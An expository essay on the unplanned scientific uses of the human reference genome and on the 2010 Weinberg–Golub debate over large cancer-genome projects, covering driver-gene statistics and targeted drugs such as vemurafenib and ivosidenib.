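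The committee wrote that a collection of random short reads would hold "little information of biological value", even if each was 200 to 600 bases long, because millions of gaps would lie between them. That was true for a genome nobody had sequenced yet, but once laboratories had a reference sequence to match reads to, 25 bases were enough for a read to be useful.

RNA sequencing applies this method to messenger RNA. A laboratory copies a tissue's RNA into cDNA, sequences millions of pieces and counts those that match each gene. Longer RNAs produce more pieces, and so do larger sequencing runs. In 2008 Ali Mortazavi, Barbara Wold and their colleagues, working with mouse tissues, corrected for both:

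expression = matching reads ÷ (RNA length in thousands of bases × millions of reads in total).

If a gene's RNA is 2,000 bases long and 400 of 20 million reads match it, its score is 400 ÷ (2 × 20) = 10 reads per thousand bases per million reads. Other groups did similar work on yeast and human cells the same year. Before then, most laboratories used microarrays, chips that could only measure genes whose sequences the makers had put on them.

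RNA sequencing only partly passes the two tests. As early as 1986, Renato Dulbecco wanted to see which genes were active in individual cells, so this aim was part of the case for the project, although his method was different. RNA sequencing also doesn't strictly require a reference genome. Researchers had been counting short tags from messenger RNA since 1995 by matching them to known gene sequences, and for a species without a reference genome, they can assemble the RNA sequences from the reads alone. A reference does make the work much easier and more accurate.

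### The blood test for Down syndrome

People with Down syndrome usually have three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two. To diagnose it before birth, doctors take cells from the placenta or the fluid around the fetus, which carries a small risk of miscarriage.

In 1997 Dennis Lo and his colleagues found fetal DNA in the blood of pregnant women by testing those carrying boys for Y-chromosome DNA. Other researchers had recently detected tumour DNA in the blood of cancer patients, and Lo wondered whether something similar happened in pregnancy. *Non-invasive prenatal diagnosis by massively parallel sequencing of maternal plasma DNA* (Lo, 2012) gives the fetus's typical share of the cell-free DNA in the mother's blood as about 10 percent.

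The other 90 percent comes from the mother, who has two copies of chromosome 21, so the fetus's third copy is hard to see. If ε is the fetal share, the amount of chromosome 21 DNA compared with a normal pregnancy is

[2(1 − ε) + 3ε] ÷ 2 = 1 + ε/2.

If 10 percent of the DNA in a pregnant woman's blood is fetal, then in a normal pregnancy 900 of every 1,000 chromosome 21 pieces come from the mother and 100 from the fetus. If the fetus has a third copy of the chromosome, its 100 pieces become 150, which raises the total to 1,050, or 5 percent more than normal.

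A laboratory needs to count a lot of pieces to detect a difference of 5 percent. If it expects N pieces, the actual number will vary by about √N through chance alone. The excess is εN/2, so its size relative to the noise is

(εN/2) ÷ √N = ε√N/2.

With 1,000 pieces, the excess is 50 and the noise about 32, so the result is unclear. With 65,700 pieces, the excess is about 3,300 and the noise about 256, and the difference is obvious.

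The second figure comes from *Noninvasive diagnosis of fetal aneuploidy by shotgun sequencing DNA from maternal blood* (Fan, Blumenfeld and colleagues, 2008). A year earlier, Lo's group and Stephen Quake's at Stanford had shown that counting pieces of DNA could work in principle, using a method that looks for chosen sequences in thousands of tiny separate reactions. By Lo's figures, a sample with 25 percent fetal DNA would need 7,680 reactions, and every halving of the fetal share would quadruple the number, so a sample with 10 percent would need 48,000. The new sequencing machines could count millions of pieces in one run.

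Quake's group sequenced DNA from the blood of 18 pregnant women. "You randomly sequence whatever is there," Christina Fan, the lead author, told Digitale (2008). Each sample produced about 10 million reads of 25 bases, about half of which matched a single place in the genome. These reads covered only about 4 percent of the genome, but all nine pregnancies with Down syndrome stood out clearly from the other nine. The study was small, and doctors had taken the blood shortly after an invasive procedure that might have released extra fetal DNA, although the group saw no sign of this. That December, a second group, including Lo, described the same approach in *Noninvasive prenatal diagnosis of fetal chromosomal aneuploidy by massively parallel genomic sequencing* (2008).

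In practice, the counts varied by more than √N because the machines read some stretches of DNA more often than others, depending on their G and C content. Fan and Quake (2010), in *Sensitivity of Noninvasive Prenatal Detection of Fetal Aneuploidy from Maternal Plasma*, weighted each read to correct for this, and the remaining variation was close to what chance alone would produce. They calculated that 10 million usable reads would reveal Down syndrome whenever the fetal share of the DNA was above 3.9 percent.

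By 2012, laboratories in the United States and parts of Asia were offering the DNA test to patients. *Maternal Reassurance, Satisfaction, and Anxiety after First-Trimester Screening for Aneuploidies* cites a meta-analysis in which the test detected 99 percent of Down syndrome cases. Its combined false-positive rate for the three most common extra-chromosome conditions was 0.13 percent. The older combination of ultrasound and blood chemistry detected 90 percent of Down syndrome cases, with a false-positive rate of 4 percent. According to *Antenatal screening for chromosomal abnormalities*, some countries, such as the Netherlands, now use the DNA test first.

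A positive result still needs confirmation. In *First‐Trimester Cell‐Free DNA Screening for Common Trisomies Using Rolling‐Circle Amplification* (De Paco Matallana, Sánchez Romero and colleagues, 2026), a test on 2,689 pregnancies in Spain found all 14 cases of Down syndrome but also gave nine false positives. Because Down syndrome is rare, a false-positive rate of just 0.3 percent meant that 39 percent of the positive results were wrong. This version of the test doesn't use sequencing. It turns DNA fragments into circles, copies them and counts them from fluorescent images, though its designers still had to know which sequences come from chromosome 21.

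In 1988 the committee predicted that the project would improve prenatal diagnosis "by direct DNA analysis". It was writing about tests for genes that cause inherited diseases, so the later test used an entirely new method for a partly new purpose. The test has since acquired an unplanned use in detecting cancer. In 2015 Diana Bianchi and her colleagues described ten pregnant women with strange test results who turned out to have cancer. Their tumours had probably been releasing abnormal DNA into their blood.

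### Neanderthals and other ancient people

Svante Pääbo's group in Leipzig published the first draft of a Neanderthal genome in 2010, using DNA from three bones found in a cave in Croatia. Most of the surviving DNA was in pieces a few dozen bases long, and chemical damage had made some C's look like T's. At least 95 percent of the DNA in the bones came from microbes. The group could not have assembled the genome from pieces like these alone, so it compared them with the human and chimpanzee genomes to pick out the Neanderthal ones and put them in place.

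The group then tested whether Neanderthals had interbred with modern humans. It took positions where an African and a non-African differ today, and where the chimpanzee shows which version is older. Let X be the number of positions where the Neanderthal shares the newer version with the non-African, and Y the number where it shares it with the African. Without interbreeding, the two should be about equal, so

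D = (X − Y) ÷ (X + Y)

should be close to zero. It was clearly positive, and the group estimated that 1 to 4 percent of the DNA of people outside Africa came from Neanderthals. Better genomes later narrowed this to about 2 percent.

Later in 2010 the group published the genome of another extinct people, the Denisovans, from a finger bone found in Siberia. Some of this ancient DNA affects health today. In 2020 Hugo Zeberg and Pääbo found that a stretch of chromosome 3 which raises the risk of severe Covid-19 came from Neanderthals.

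Sequencing ancient genomes depends on the reference more than any other use discussed here, sometimes too much. Pieces of DNA that closely resemble the reference are easier to place, so researchers are most likely to miss DNA that was unlike ours. The committee did expect the sequence to reveal a lot about human evolution, but through comparisons with living species such as the mouse. Biologists had already recovered short DNA sequences from a museum specimen of the quagga, an extinct zebra, in 1984, but sequencing the whole genome of an extinct human was a much bolder idea.

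### CRISPR targets and forensic genealogy

The gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts DNA where it matches a guide, a piece of RNA that researchers design. Biochemists described the standard version in 2012, and several groups used it in human cells in early 2013. Its guide matches 20 bases, and two G's must lie just beyond them. CRISPR sometimes also cuts where the match is imperfect.

If the genome were a random string of letters, about 375 million places on its two strands would have the two G's in the right position. There are 32,551 sequences that differ from a given guide in at most three bases. The expected number of such places is therefore

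375,000,000 × 32,551 ÷ 4^20 ≈ 11.

Most of these sites will probably never be cut, but a laboratory that wants to treat patients needs to know where they are. Finding them requires the whole genome sequence, including the non-coding parts. Researchers who want to disable every gene in turn, as biologists did in yeast, also need a complete list of the genes.

A single reference genome can miss places where a gene-editing treatment might cut DNA. In 2023 a group at Boston Children's Hospital and elsewhere examined the guide RNA that directs the cut in Casgevy, the sickle-cell treatment. The group found that a variant missing from the standard reference, and carried mainly by people of African ancestry, creates an extra place where the treatment might cut.

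The 1988 committee expected the project to help with gene therapy, but nobody then knew what CRISPR was for. Japanese researchers had reported these unusual repeats in bacterial DNA only the year before.

Forensic genealogy became famous in April 2018, when police in California arrested Joseph DeAngelo for murders committed in the 1970s and 1980s. Standard police profiles record about 20 short repeats, which can identify a person or a close relative. In this case, investigators tested hundreds of thousands of variants in DNA from a crime scene and uploaded the results to GEDmatch, a website where people look for relatives. The site can identify distant cousins by the long stretches of chromosome they share. Genealogists then built family trees from the matches until they reached a suspect.

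Third cousins share less than 1 percent of their DNA on average, but that is often enough to show that they are related. In 2018 Yaniv Erlich and his colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of DNA database searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative.

This use depends more on knowing the order of variants than on the sequence between them, so a good enough map might have made it possible. The committee did not describe this use, though it did ask whether screening someone "for the benefit or profit of some other person or institution" could ever be appropriate. It had employers and insurers in mind, but the question applies equally to people whose cousins have uploaded their DNA.

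### Models trained on genomes

AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind announced in June 2025, is a neural network that takes up to a million bases of DNA as input. For many kinds of cell, it predicts how active the genes are, how the cell splices their RNA and which stretches of DNA are open to regulatory proteins. Its developers trained it on the human and mouse reference genomes and on laboratory measurements, many of them from public projects such as ENCODE. To estimate what a mutation does, researchers run the model on the sequence with and without the mutation and compare the predictions. In a preprint, the developers reported that it matched or beat the best existing models on 24 of 26 tests of this kind.

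The model should help researchers interpret non-coding variants from genome-wide association studies. But its developers warned that they had not designed or validated it for making predictions from a person's whole genome.

The Arc Institute in California and its partners released Evo 2 in February 2025. The model learns from sequence alone by repeatedly predicting the next base, much as a language model predicts the next word. A mutation that makes a sequence much less probable according to the model is more likely to be harmful. Evo 2's training data contained about 9.3 trillion bases from all kinds of organisms. A single human genome would make up about 0.03 percent of that, so Evo 2 depends much less on the human reference than AlphaGenome does.

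The planners came fairly close to anticipating the purpose of these models. The committee expected better computer methods for finding genes, and hoped that comparing genomes would begin to reveal "the rules that govern gene regulation". The models can predict many effects of regulation, but they don't produce an explicit set of rules.

### Daily release and the Bermuda principles

All of these researchers could download the reference genome for free. The committee had insisted on free access in 1988, calling human sequences a "public trust" that nobody should copyright. A 1992 policy gave laboratories six months to deposit their data. In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should release new human sequence every day.

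*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily release to the worm biologists John Sulston and Robert Waterston, whose laboratories already shared their data this way. It helped them catch mistakes and avoid duplicating one another's work. In the human project it also addressed worries about gene patents. Germany, France and Japan had policies that conflicted with the agreement, but NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing and had most of the influence. The decision seems to have been less deliberate than its fame suggests. Richard Durbin of the Sanger Centre told Maxson in 2012 that the release policy came out of the meeting but was not its main aim.

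In the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, David Haussler says that biomedical researchers had never seriously discussed data sharing before the project. This is an exaggeration, because Maxson Jones and colleagues describe earlier sharing among protein crystallographers and among yeast and mouse biologists. But sharing was unusual in human genetics.

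The best evidence that open release mattered comes from genes that, for a time, only Celera had sequenced. Celera charged for access to them for up to two years. In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams found that these genes later had 20 to 30 percent less research and product development than genes that had always been public. Patents may have done less harm than the project's leaders feared. In 2019 Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that, on average, gene patents had little effect on later research.

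Daily release probably made little difference to the uses described here, since the earliest of them dates from 2008, years after the sequence would have appeared in journals anyway. Free access and the habit of sharing that the project encouraged mattered more. According to Cook-Deegan (2017), the open approach has lasted, but daily unrestricted release has had to adapt to new constraints, such as privacy. In 2008 geneticists showed that they could sometimes tell from a study's summary figures whether a particular person had taken part, and NIH removed such figures from open websites.

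### What made each use possible

| Use | Date | What it needs from the reference | What else it needed most | What the planners foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA sequencing | 2008 | The gene each read came from | Cheap sequencing | The aim |
| Prenatal blood test | 2008 | The chromosome each read came from | Cheap sequencing | Prenatal DNA tests, but for single genes |
| Neanderthal genome | 2010 | Places for short, damaged pieces | Cheap sequencing | Evolutionary research on living species |
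| CRISPR targets | 2013 | The target and any similar sequences | A discovery about bacteria | Gene therapy by other means |
| Forensic genealogy | 2018 | The order of variants | Cheap DNA chips and volunteers' data | The general ethical problem |
| AlphaGenome and Evo 2 | 2025 | Training data | Open databases and computing power | The aim, in part |

The committee's prediction therefore came true in a weaker sense than its wording suggests. The planners had foreseen many of the aims, at least roughly, but later scientists found methods the planners had not imagined. Forensic genealogy is the clearest case of a new purpose, but it is also among the uses that least need the full sequence.

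The first three uses depended as much on cheap sequencing, which mostly came after the project ended, as on the reference. Neither could easily have replaced the other, because the cheap machines produced only short reads, which were hard to assemble without a reference.

### What else the money could have bought

The most serious objection is that any large research programme produces benefits nobody planned, and that other uses of the money would have produced some too. A well-known 2011 estimate by Battelle, an American research organisation, did not account for this. It credited the genome project with $796 billion of economic activity by 2010, or $141 for every dollar the government had spent. The foundation of a company that sold sequencing machines paid for the study. The total includes much of the genomics industry, some of which would have existed anyway, and does not subtract what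 the same people and money would have produced elsewhere.

CRISPR supports this objection. It came from small groups studying how bacteria resist viruses, the sort of work that critics in 1990 wanted to protect. Those groups did benefit from open sequence data. In 2005 researchers found in public databases that parts of CRISPR matched viral sequences, and guessed from this what it was for. Still, if the project's money had funded ordinary grants instead, some of them might have led to something just as useful.

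The objection is less convincing for uses that need nearly the whole sequence. Ordinary grants would have produced many sequenced genes but probably not a reference genome, because no single laboratory had a reason to read the DNA in between. A smaller genome project might not have produced one either. In *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project and Genomics*, Donohue and Love write that when Watson left in 1992, the project could have shrunk to the medically or biologically relevant parts of the genome.

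If laboratories had sequenced only the 1.5 percent of the genome that codes for protein, only about 1,000 of the 65,700 pieces of chromosome 21 in the 2008 prenatal test would have matched anything. With so few matches, an excess of 50 is hard to tell from random variation of 32. Researchers could have made up for this with many more reads, or by counting chosen sequences as the 2007 method did, so women would probably still have had a test, but later or at a higher price. For most of the Neanderthal DNA, researchers would have had no human sequence to compare it with.

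Without the project, someone else, perhaps a company, might still have sequenced the whole genome later. In that case, the project deserves credit for the years it saved and for making the sequence free, but not for everything that people have since done with it. The number of years is a guess, because the committee did not allow for a company like Celera when it forecast a long delay.

The comparison will always tend to favour the project, because nobody can list the discoveries that scientists would have made with grants they never received.

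## Hypotheses first or data first: the 2010 exchange over cancer genomes

In *Point: Hypotheses first*, Weinberg argued that funding agencies were dividing the money for cancer research badly. *Nature* published the article on 1 April 2010, in an issue marking ten years since the draft human genome, with Todd Golub's *Counterpoint: Data first* on the facing page. Golub was at the Broad Institute, a large genomics centre in the same city as Weinberg's laboratory.

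Weinberg had opposed sequencing the whole genome in the 1980s. His laboratory had also helped to find the first human oncogene, a mutated RAS gene. An oncogene is a gene that makes cells multiply when a mutation changes or overactivates it. Golub was known for a 1999 study that distinguished two kinds of leukaemia by which genes were active in them. Neither article gives references.

### Weinberg's case

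Weinberg began by writing that biology had changed in the twentieth century from a descriptive science into one that tests hypotheses, a change he thought had brought enormous benefits. He called the genome project's successes "indisputable", because tens of thousands of research programmes had used the sequence, and he did not repeat his old objection to it. He criticised the large projects that followed it.

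One of his targets was tumour sequencing, which he said had produced modest results so far: a few new cancer genes, including *BRAF*, *IDH1* and *IDH2*, some rearranged chromosomes in prostate cancer, and a general measure of how unstable tumour genomes are. The projects had not established how many mutations it takes to make a human tumour. He thought each new idea had been very expensive, though he expected the cost to fall as the technology became cheaper.

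Weinberg was harsher about attempts to draw wiring diagrams of all the signals inside a cell. Biologists call these diagrams "hairballs" because they contain so many crossing lines. He found them pretty but thought they had explained very little about why cells behave as they do.

His main worry was money. He asked whether one large project was worth the loss of 20 or 30 small ones, when small projects had produced new ideas every year for half a century. He predicted that talented young people would stop going into biology if they couldn't get money to start a laboratory.

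Weinberg approved of some large-scale methods. He praised expression arrays, chips that measure which genes are active in a tumour, because they had shown that some cancers thought to be a single disease were several diseases that responded differently to treatment. He also called interference screens "remarkably productive". In these screens, researchers turn down thousands of genes one at a time, as they had done in worms. He described the screens as a blend of old and new, since researchers know what effect they are looking for but not which genes they will find.

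These exceptions make his position more sensible than his title suggests. He liked expression arrays, which measure thousands of genes without a hypothesis about any of them, so he can't have objected to collecting data first. He was comparing what each method had produced for its cost, and he misjudged one item. Arul Chinnaiyan's group found the prostate cancer rearrangements in 2005 by searching expression array data, so the credit belongs to a method he liked.

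### Golub's reply

*Out with the old, in with the new* (2010), a student's blog post about the exchange, quotes Golub's starting point, that cancer still killed half a million Americans a year despite decades of research. Golub also wrote that researchers would struggle to tell signal from noise without comprehensive data on cancer genomes.

His best-known example was imatinib, the drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, which shows what can follow from knowing the genetic fault behind a cancer. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an unusually small chromosome in patients' leukaemia cells. Janet Rowley showed in 1973 that it results from two chromosomes swapping pieces, and in the 1980s others found that the swap joins two genes into one, called *BCR-ABL*, whose protein keeps the cell dividing. Chemists then made imatinib, which blocks the protein. The FDA approved it in 2001, and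 in the main trial 83 percent of the patients who started on it were alive ten years later.

Researchers found *BCR-ABL* without sequencing a genome. They looked down a microscope without a hypothesis, then tested hypotheses for about 30 years. The student was wrong to write that sequencing whole genomes in the 1990s led to imatinib, because no one had sequenced a human genome by then. The case supports Golub's view that the genetic fault is the right place to start, but it doesn't show that sequencing thousands of tumours is the best way to find one.

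*The value of cancer genomics* (2010), a blog post by someone working in genomics, called Weinberg "very stingy" about what the results were worth and listed several discoveries he had left out. Some of them, such as the division of a common lymphoma into several diseases, came from expression arrays, and Weinberg had already allowed for that kind of result. The post made a better argument that sequencing could test laboratory findings. Laboratories had identified many genes that could turn cells cancerous in a dish, and sequencing real tumours showed that some of the most potent were hardly ever mutated in patients.

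Weinberg's count was fair for 2010. Proffitt reported in *Futreal's Deeper and Wider Approach to Cancer Genomes* (2010) that Andy Futreal, who directed the Cancer Genome Project at Britain's Sanger Institute, told a meeting that November that systematic sequencing had yielded five genes. "It's a small list," Futreal said, but he was optimistic. Some critics wanted only to delay the projects. In Ledford's *The Cancer Genome Challenge* (2010), the cancer researcher Ari Melnick asked why they didn't wait a few years for cheaper machines.

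### The Cancer Genome Atlas

The Cancer Genome Atlas was the largest American project of the kind Weinberg had in mind. The National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute began it in 2006 with a $100 million pilot on brain, lung and ovarian cancer. In 2009 they announced about $275 million more, including $175 million from the government's economic stimulus. The atlas had covered 33 cancers and more than 11,000 samples by the time it ended in 2016, according to Plutynski (2026), in *The Cancer Genome Atlas Project*.

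For each patient, the atlas compared DNA from the tumour with DNA from healthy tissue. The differences are mutations the patient acquired during life. The atlas was looking for the few mutations that help cause the tumour, called drivers, among a majority that are merely present in it, called passengers. Its first study, of the brain cancer glioblastoma, covered about 200 tumours and only about 600 chosen genes. Later studies sequenced every exon, and the atlas also measured gene activity and extra or missing copies of DNA.

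No one knew at first how many tumours to sequence. Timothy Ley, who worked on acute myeloid leukaemia, told Plutynski that his group calculated a target of 200 after looking at its first 24 genomes. Ramaswamy Govindan, of the lung cancer team, said the team chose a target of 500 for each of two types partly because it was a round number.

Ley also said that collecting the leukaemia samples and recording what happened to the patients cost far more than sequencing their exomes. Weinberg expected cheaper technology to reduce the cost of each discovery, but it can't do much about the cost of collecting samples and tracking patients.

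The atlas produced new ways of classifying cancers as well as lists of genes. Its four main types of breast cancer closely resembled groups researchers had found with expression arrays in 2000. Its 2013 study of cancer of the womb lining was more useful to doctors. About 7 percent of the tumours had a fault in *POLE*, a gene for copying DNA, and a very large number of mutations, yet patients with these tumours rarely relapsed. The international staging system for this cancer has taken the *POLE* fault into account since 2023.

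### Why more tumours produced more false drivers

To find drivers, researchers look for genes with more mutations than chance would produce. This means they have to estimate the number expected by chance, and their early estimates were wrong.

Lawrence, Stojanov and colleagues (2014), in *Discovery and saturation analysis of cancer genes across 21 tumor types*, a study with Golub among its authors, used a simple formula for the background. If mutations arise at a rate of μ per base, and a gene has L coding bases, the chance that a tumour has at least one protein-changing mutation in the gene is

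p = 1 − (1 − μ)^(3L/4).

The exponent contains 3/4 because about a quarter of mutations in coding DNA leave the protein unchanged. In squamous lung cancer, μ is about 9.9 per million bases. For a gene with 1,500 coding bases, p is about 1.1 percent, so about two of 178 tumours would have a mutation in that gene by chance alone. The gene for titin, a huge muscle protein, has about 100,000 coding bases, so p is 52 percent, and about 93 of the 178 tumours should have a mutation in it even if the gene has nothing to do with cancer. Titin turned up repeatedly in the early results, and researchers learned to correct for a gene's length.

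That wasn't enough, because the mutation rate also differs between patients and between parts of the genome. Genes that cells copy late or seldom use mutate more often. Suppose a program uses a rate at which a certain gene would be mutated by chance in 1 percent of tumours, when the true figure is 2 percent. In 100 tumours, it predicts one with the mutation and there are two, which is unremarkable. In 5,000 tumours, it predicts 50 and there are 100. Chance variation is only about 7, so the program reports the gene as a driver with high confidence. This is why the lists of supposed drivers grew longer and less plausible as the atlas added samples.

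In 2013 Lawrence's group showed that the usual methods identified 450 genes as significantly mutated in 178 squamous lung cancers, including genes for smell receptors. The 2014 study used better estimates of the background mutation rate and found 11 in the same number of tumours.

Plutynski cites a 2018 analysis suggesting that up to 40 percent of the positive findings in the atlas's original papers may have been wrong, partly because of the quality of the samples. But other researchers could find and correct the errors because the atlas had made its data available.

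### How complete the list of drivers is

Lawrence and colleagues analysed 4,742 tumours and found 219 candidate cancer genes at their stricter standard, of which they expected about 40 to be false. A looser version of the list included 60 of the 82 genes already known to drive the cancers they studied. Most of the others had too few mutations in the sample to stand out. One analysis of sequencing data had therefore largely rediscovered what laboratories had found over about 30 years. It also identified 33 new genes with a plausible role in cancer.

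The group then repeated the analysis on smaller random samples to see whether discoveries were slowing down. Nearly all genes mutated in more than 20 percent of a cancer's patients were known, but the discovery of genes mutated in fewer than 5 percent was accelerating as the sample grew. The group estimated that finding most of the genes mutated in at least 2 percent of patients would take about 650 tumours for a cancer with few mutations and about 5,300 for melanoma. It recommended an average of about 1,700 tumours for each of at least 50 cancers, or 85,000 in all.

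In 2010, an international consortium that included the atlas expected to pay nearly $20 million to sequence 500 tumours of one type, about $40,000 each. At that price, 85,000 tumours would cost $3.4 billion, more than the Human Genome Project. Sequencing later became much cheaper, which is an argument for waiting, as Melnick suggested.

Lawrence thought the rare drivers were worth finding. He told Bio-IT World's *Plotting the Discovery Curve* (2014) that genes involved in only 1 or 2 percent of patients still matter to millions of people. In *Nearing saturation of cancer driver gene discovery*, Hsiehchen and Hsieh (2018) found that the atlas's rate of new driver discoveries was falling rapidly as the number of samples grew, and they warned against sequencing "for the sake of sequencing". The two findings are compatible if most of the genes left to find are rare. A later study of cancer of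 the upper throat, *An Integrative Analysis of Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Genomes*, fits this explanation. After about 250 samples, it found no new drivers present in at least 5 percent of patients but continued to find rarer ones.

| Study | Tumours | Driver genes |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues, 2014 | 4,742 | 219 |
| Bailey and colleagues, 2018 | 9,423 | 299 |
| Kinnersley and colleagues, 2024 | 10,478 | 330 |

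The second study, *Comprehensive Characterization of Cancer Driver Genes and Mutations* (Bailey, Tokheim and colleagues, 2018), used a combination of 26 computer programs to analyze the atlas's final data. The third, *Analysis of 10,478 cancer genomes identifies candidate driver genes* (Kinnersley, Sud and colleagues, 2024), used whole genomes from British patients and recovered 61 percent of the drivers that others had reported. The total number of drivers is still unsettled, since other studies have listed as few as 132 and as many as 460.

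Sequencing also misses some cancer genes. According to *Challenges in identifying cancer genes by analysis of exome sequencing data* (2016), programs that analyse exomes detected between 13 and 60 percent of the known cancer genes they should have found. Gene-interference screens and expression arrays, the two methods Weinberg had exempted from his criticism, pointed to many of the missing genes. Larger samples would only partly solve the problem.

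### BRAF

*BRAF* was on Weinberg's list of modest results. The Sanger Institute's Cancer Genome Project found its role in cancer in 2002, at the start of a plan to search every gene. The group began with genes in signalling pathways already known to go wrong in cancer, one of which involves RAS, the protein Weinberg's laboratory had worked on. The group found *BRAF* mutations in about two-thirds of the melanomas it tested, though later studies put the figure at about half. Nearly all the mutations affect the same amino acid and leave the protein permanently switched on.

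The FDA approved vemurafenib, which blocks the mutant protein, in August 2011, 16 months after Weinberg's article. In a trial of 675 patients with advanced melanoma and this mutation, 84 percent of those on the drug were alive after six months, compared with 64 percent of those on chemotherapy. Tumours shrank substantially in 48 percent of patients on the drug and 5 percent of those on chemotherapy.

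Most tumours started growing again within a year. Adding a second drug that blocks the next protein in the pathway delayed this regrowth, and about a third of patients on one such combination were alive after five years. But immunotherapy, which came mainly from hypothesis-driven research on the immune system, has since turned out to be the better first treatment. In a trial published in 2022, 72 percent of patients with *BRAF*-mutant melanoma who started with immunotherapy were alive after two years, compared with 52 percent of those who started with the *BRAF* combination.

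The same mutation occurs in about one in ten colorectal cancers, but vemurafenib alone shrinks only about 5 percent of these tumours. A catalogue of mutations can't explain this difference. In 2012 René Bernards and his colleagues in Amsterdam found the reason with an interference screen. When the drug blocks *BRAF* in colon cells, a growth signal from another protein, EGFR, becomes stronger and keeps the cells growing. Doctors now give these patients drugs against both proteins, a combination that increased median survival from 5.9 to 9.3 months in a large trial.

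### IDH1 and IDH2

*IDH1* is better evidence for sequencing without a hypothesis. The gene makes an enzyme that helps cells process nutrients, and nobody expected it to matter in cancer. According to Ledford, researchers first saw a mutation in it in 2006, in one of 35 colorectal cancers. They checked about 300 more and found no others, but *IDH1* mutations were later found in 12 percent of glioblastomas and 8 percent of acute myeloid leukaemias.

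In 2009, biochemists found that the altered enzyme makes large amounts of a substance that healthy cells contain only in traces. This substance keeps immature cells from developing normally. Other researchers had meanwhile looked at *IDH2* because it is similar to *IDH1*, and found that it was mutated in some of the same cancers. The first step was discovery science, while the later ones depended on specific hypotheses.

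The company Agios was already looking for a drug when Weinberg wrote. These are the main results:

| Drug and target | Cancer | Trial result | FDA approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enasidenib, *IDH2* | Relapsed acute myeloid leukaemia | Complete remission in 19% of patients | 2017 |
| Ivosidenib, *IDH1* | Relapsed acute myeloid leukaemia | Complete remission in 25% of patients | 2018 |
| Ivosidenib with chemotherapy | Newly diagnosed acute myeloid leukaemia | Median survival 24.0 months, against 7.9 with chemotherapy alone | 2022 |
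| Vorasidenib, *IDH1* and *IDH2* | Slow-growing glioma, a brain tumour | Median 27.7 months before the tumour grew, against 11.1 with a placebo | 2024 |

The first two trials had no comparison group. When researchers later compared enasidenib with ordinary care in older patients, median survival was 6.5 months with the drug and 6.2 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The vorasidenib trial was a proper comparison, but it doesn't yet show whether patients live longer. The ivosidenib result in new patients is the strongest of the four, although the trial had only 146 participants.

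Weinberg was right that the genes had done little for patients by April 2010, but it was too soon to judge them by that, since *IDH1* had been linked to brain cancer for less than two years. However, the Sanger Institute found *BRAF*, and a Johns Hopkins University group much smaller than the atlas found *IDH1*, so neither gene is a success for the atlas.

### How many patients benefit

Most patients don't have a mutation that a drug can exploit. Bailey and colleagues found a "putative clinically actionable" event in 57 percent of the atlas's tumours, but some of those would lead only to an experimental drug or one approved for another cancer. *Identification of relevant genetic alterations in cancer using topological data analysis* reports that 75 percent of patients with 12 of the atlas's cancers had a mutation in a significant gene. Of those patients, 24 percent had one in a gene with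 an approved drug, which is 18 percent of all the patients.

A drug may still not work in someone who has the right mutation. In 2021 Alyson Haslam, Vinay Prasad and a colleague published the latest national estimate of how many patients respond, based on American cancer statistics and the results of drug trials. They estimated that 13.6 percent of patients with advanced cancer were eligible for a genome-targeted drug in 2020, and that 7.0 percent, or roughly 40,000 Americans a year, would respond to one. In 2006, 2.7 percent would have responded.

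A response means that the tumour shrinks by a certain amount, usually for months rather than years, so 7 percent is not a cure rate. The estimate also includes drugs that were developed without cancer genome projects. Plutynski points out that trastuzumab, for breast cancer, reached the market in 1998 and gefitinib, for lung cancer, in 2003. Researchers discovered the mutations that make lung cancers respond to gefitinib only in 2004, after doctors had noticed that the drug worked very well in a few people.

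More patients have become eligible since 2020. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, the share of sequenced tumours with a change that could guide standard treatment rose from 9 percent in 2017 to 32 percent in 2022. These figures cover only eligibility at one specialist hospital, and nobody has shown that the share of patients who respond has grown as quickly.

Trials that match drugs to mutations, regardless of cancer type, have had weaker results than the best single drugs. In the French SHIVA trial, published in 2015, 195 patients received either a drug matched to their tumour's changes or their doctor's choice. The median time before the cancer progressed was 2.3 months with matching and 2.0 without, which is no real difference. The Italian ROME trial, published ten years later, used better drugs and had 400 patients. Tumours shrank in 17.5 percent of the matched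 group and 10 percent of the comparison group, and the median time before progression was 3.5 months with matching and 2.8 without.

Golub was therefore right that finding genetic faults would lead to more drugs like imatinib, though few have worked nearly as well. For most people with advanced cancer, sequencing the tumour still doesn't lead to a drug that shrinks it.

### Weinberg's other claims

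Weinberg complained in 2010 that nobody agreed on how many mutations a tumour needs. In 2020 an international study of more than 2,600 whole tumour genomes found an average of four or five driver mutations per tumour. Estimates still vary. The method paper *FI-Net* gives a usual range of two to eight, and Lawrence suggests about ten. In the throat cancer study, 45 percent of patients had no known driver. Researchers had already inferred a similar number decades earlier from how cancer becomes more common with age. They concluded that most adult tumours need about five to seven mutations, and sequencing mainly identified which ones.

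Weinberg's verdict on wiring diagrams still looks reasonable, as none of the *BRAF* or *IDH* drugs came from one, though supporters haven't given up on them. Nevan Krogan of the University of California, San Francisco, believes that different mutations can cause similar tumours by disrupting the same network of proteins, so repairing the network might help many patients. He argued in a UCSF profile (2016) that researchers should study the connections in the data they already have instead of collecting more. Weinberg would presumably agree that they shouldn't collect more.

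The claim that big projects displace small ones is easier to check for the atlas than for big biology in general. The atlas was to receive about $50 million a year in 2010 and 2011, excluding stimulus money. That would have paid for about 125 average NIH research grants, which then cost about $400,000 a year each. This is far more than the 20 or 30 in Weinberg's question, but well under 1 percent of the research grants NIH was funding. As in 1990, people whose applications had failed could easily blame the large project, but it was too small to explain most of the failures.

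Small laboratories were struggling. NIH funded about a third of research grant applications in 2000 and fewer than a fifth in 2013. Most of that fall had happened by 2006, when the atlas was beginning. The rate fell mainly because the NIH budget stopped growing after 2003 and because applications increased greatly, encouraged by the earlier doubling of the budget.

It is harder to say whether this drove away the brightest young people, as Weinberg predicted, because nobody measures how bright young scientists are. American universities awarded more biomedical doctorates at the end of the 2010s than at the beginning. Scientists with PhDs were on average about 42 when they received their first major NIH grant, up from about 36 in 1980, but nearly all of that increase came before the atlas.

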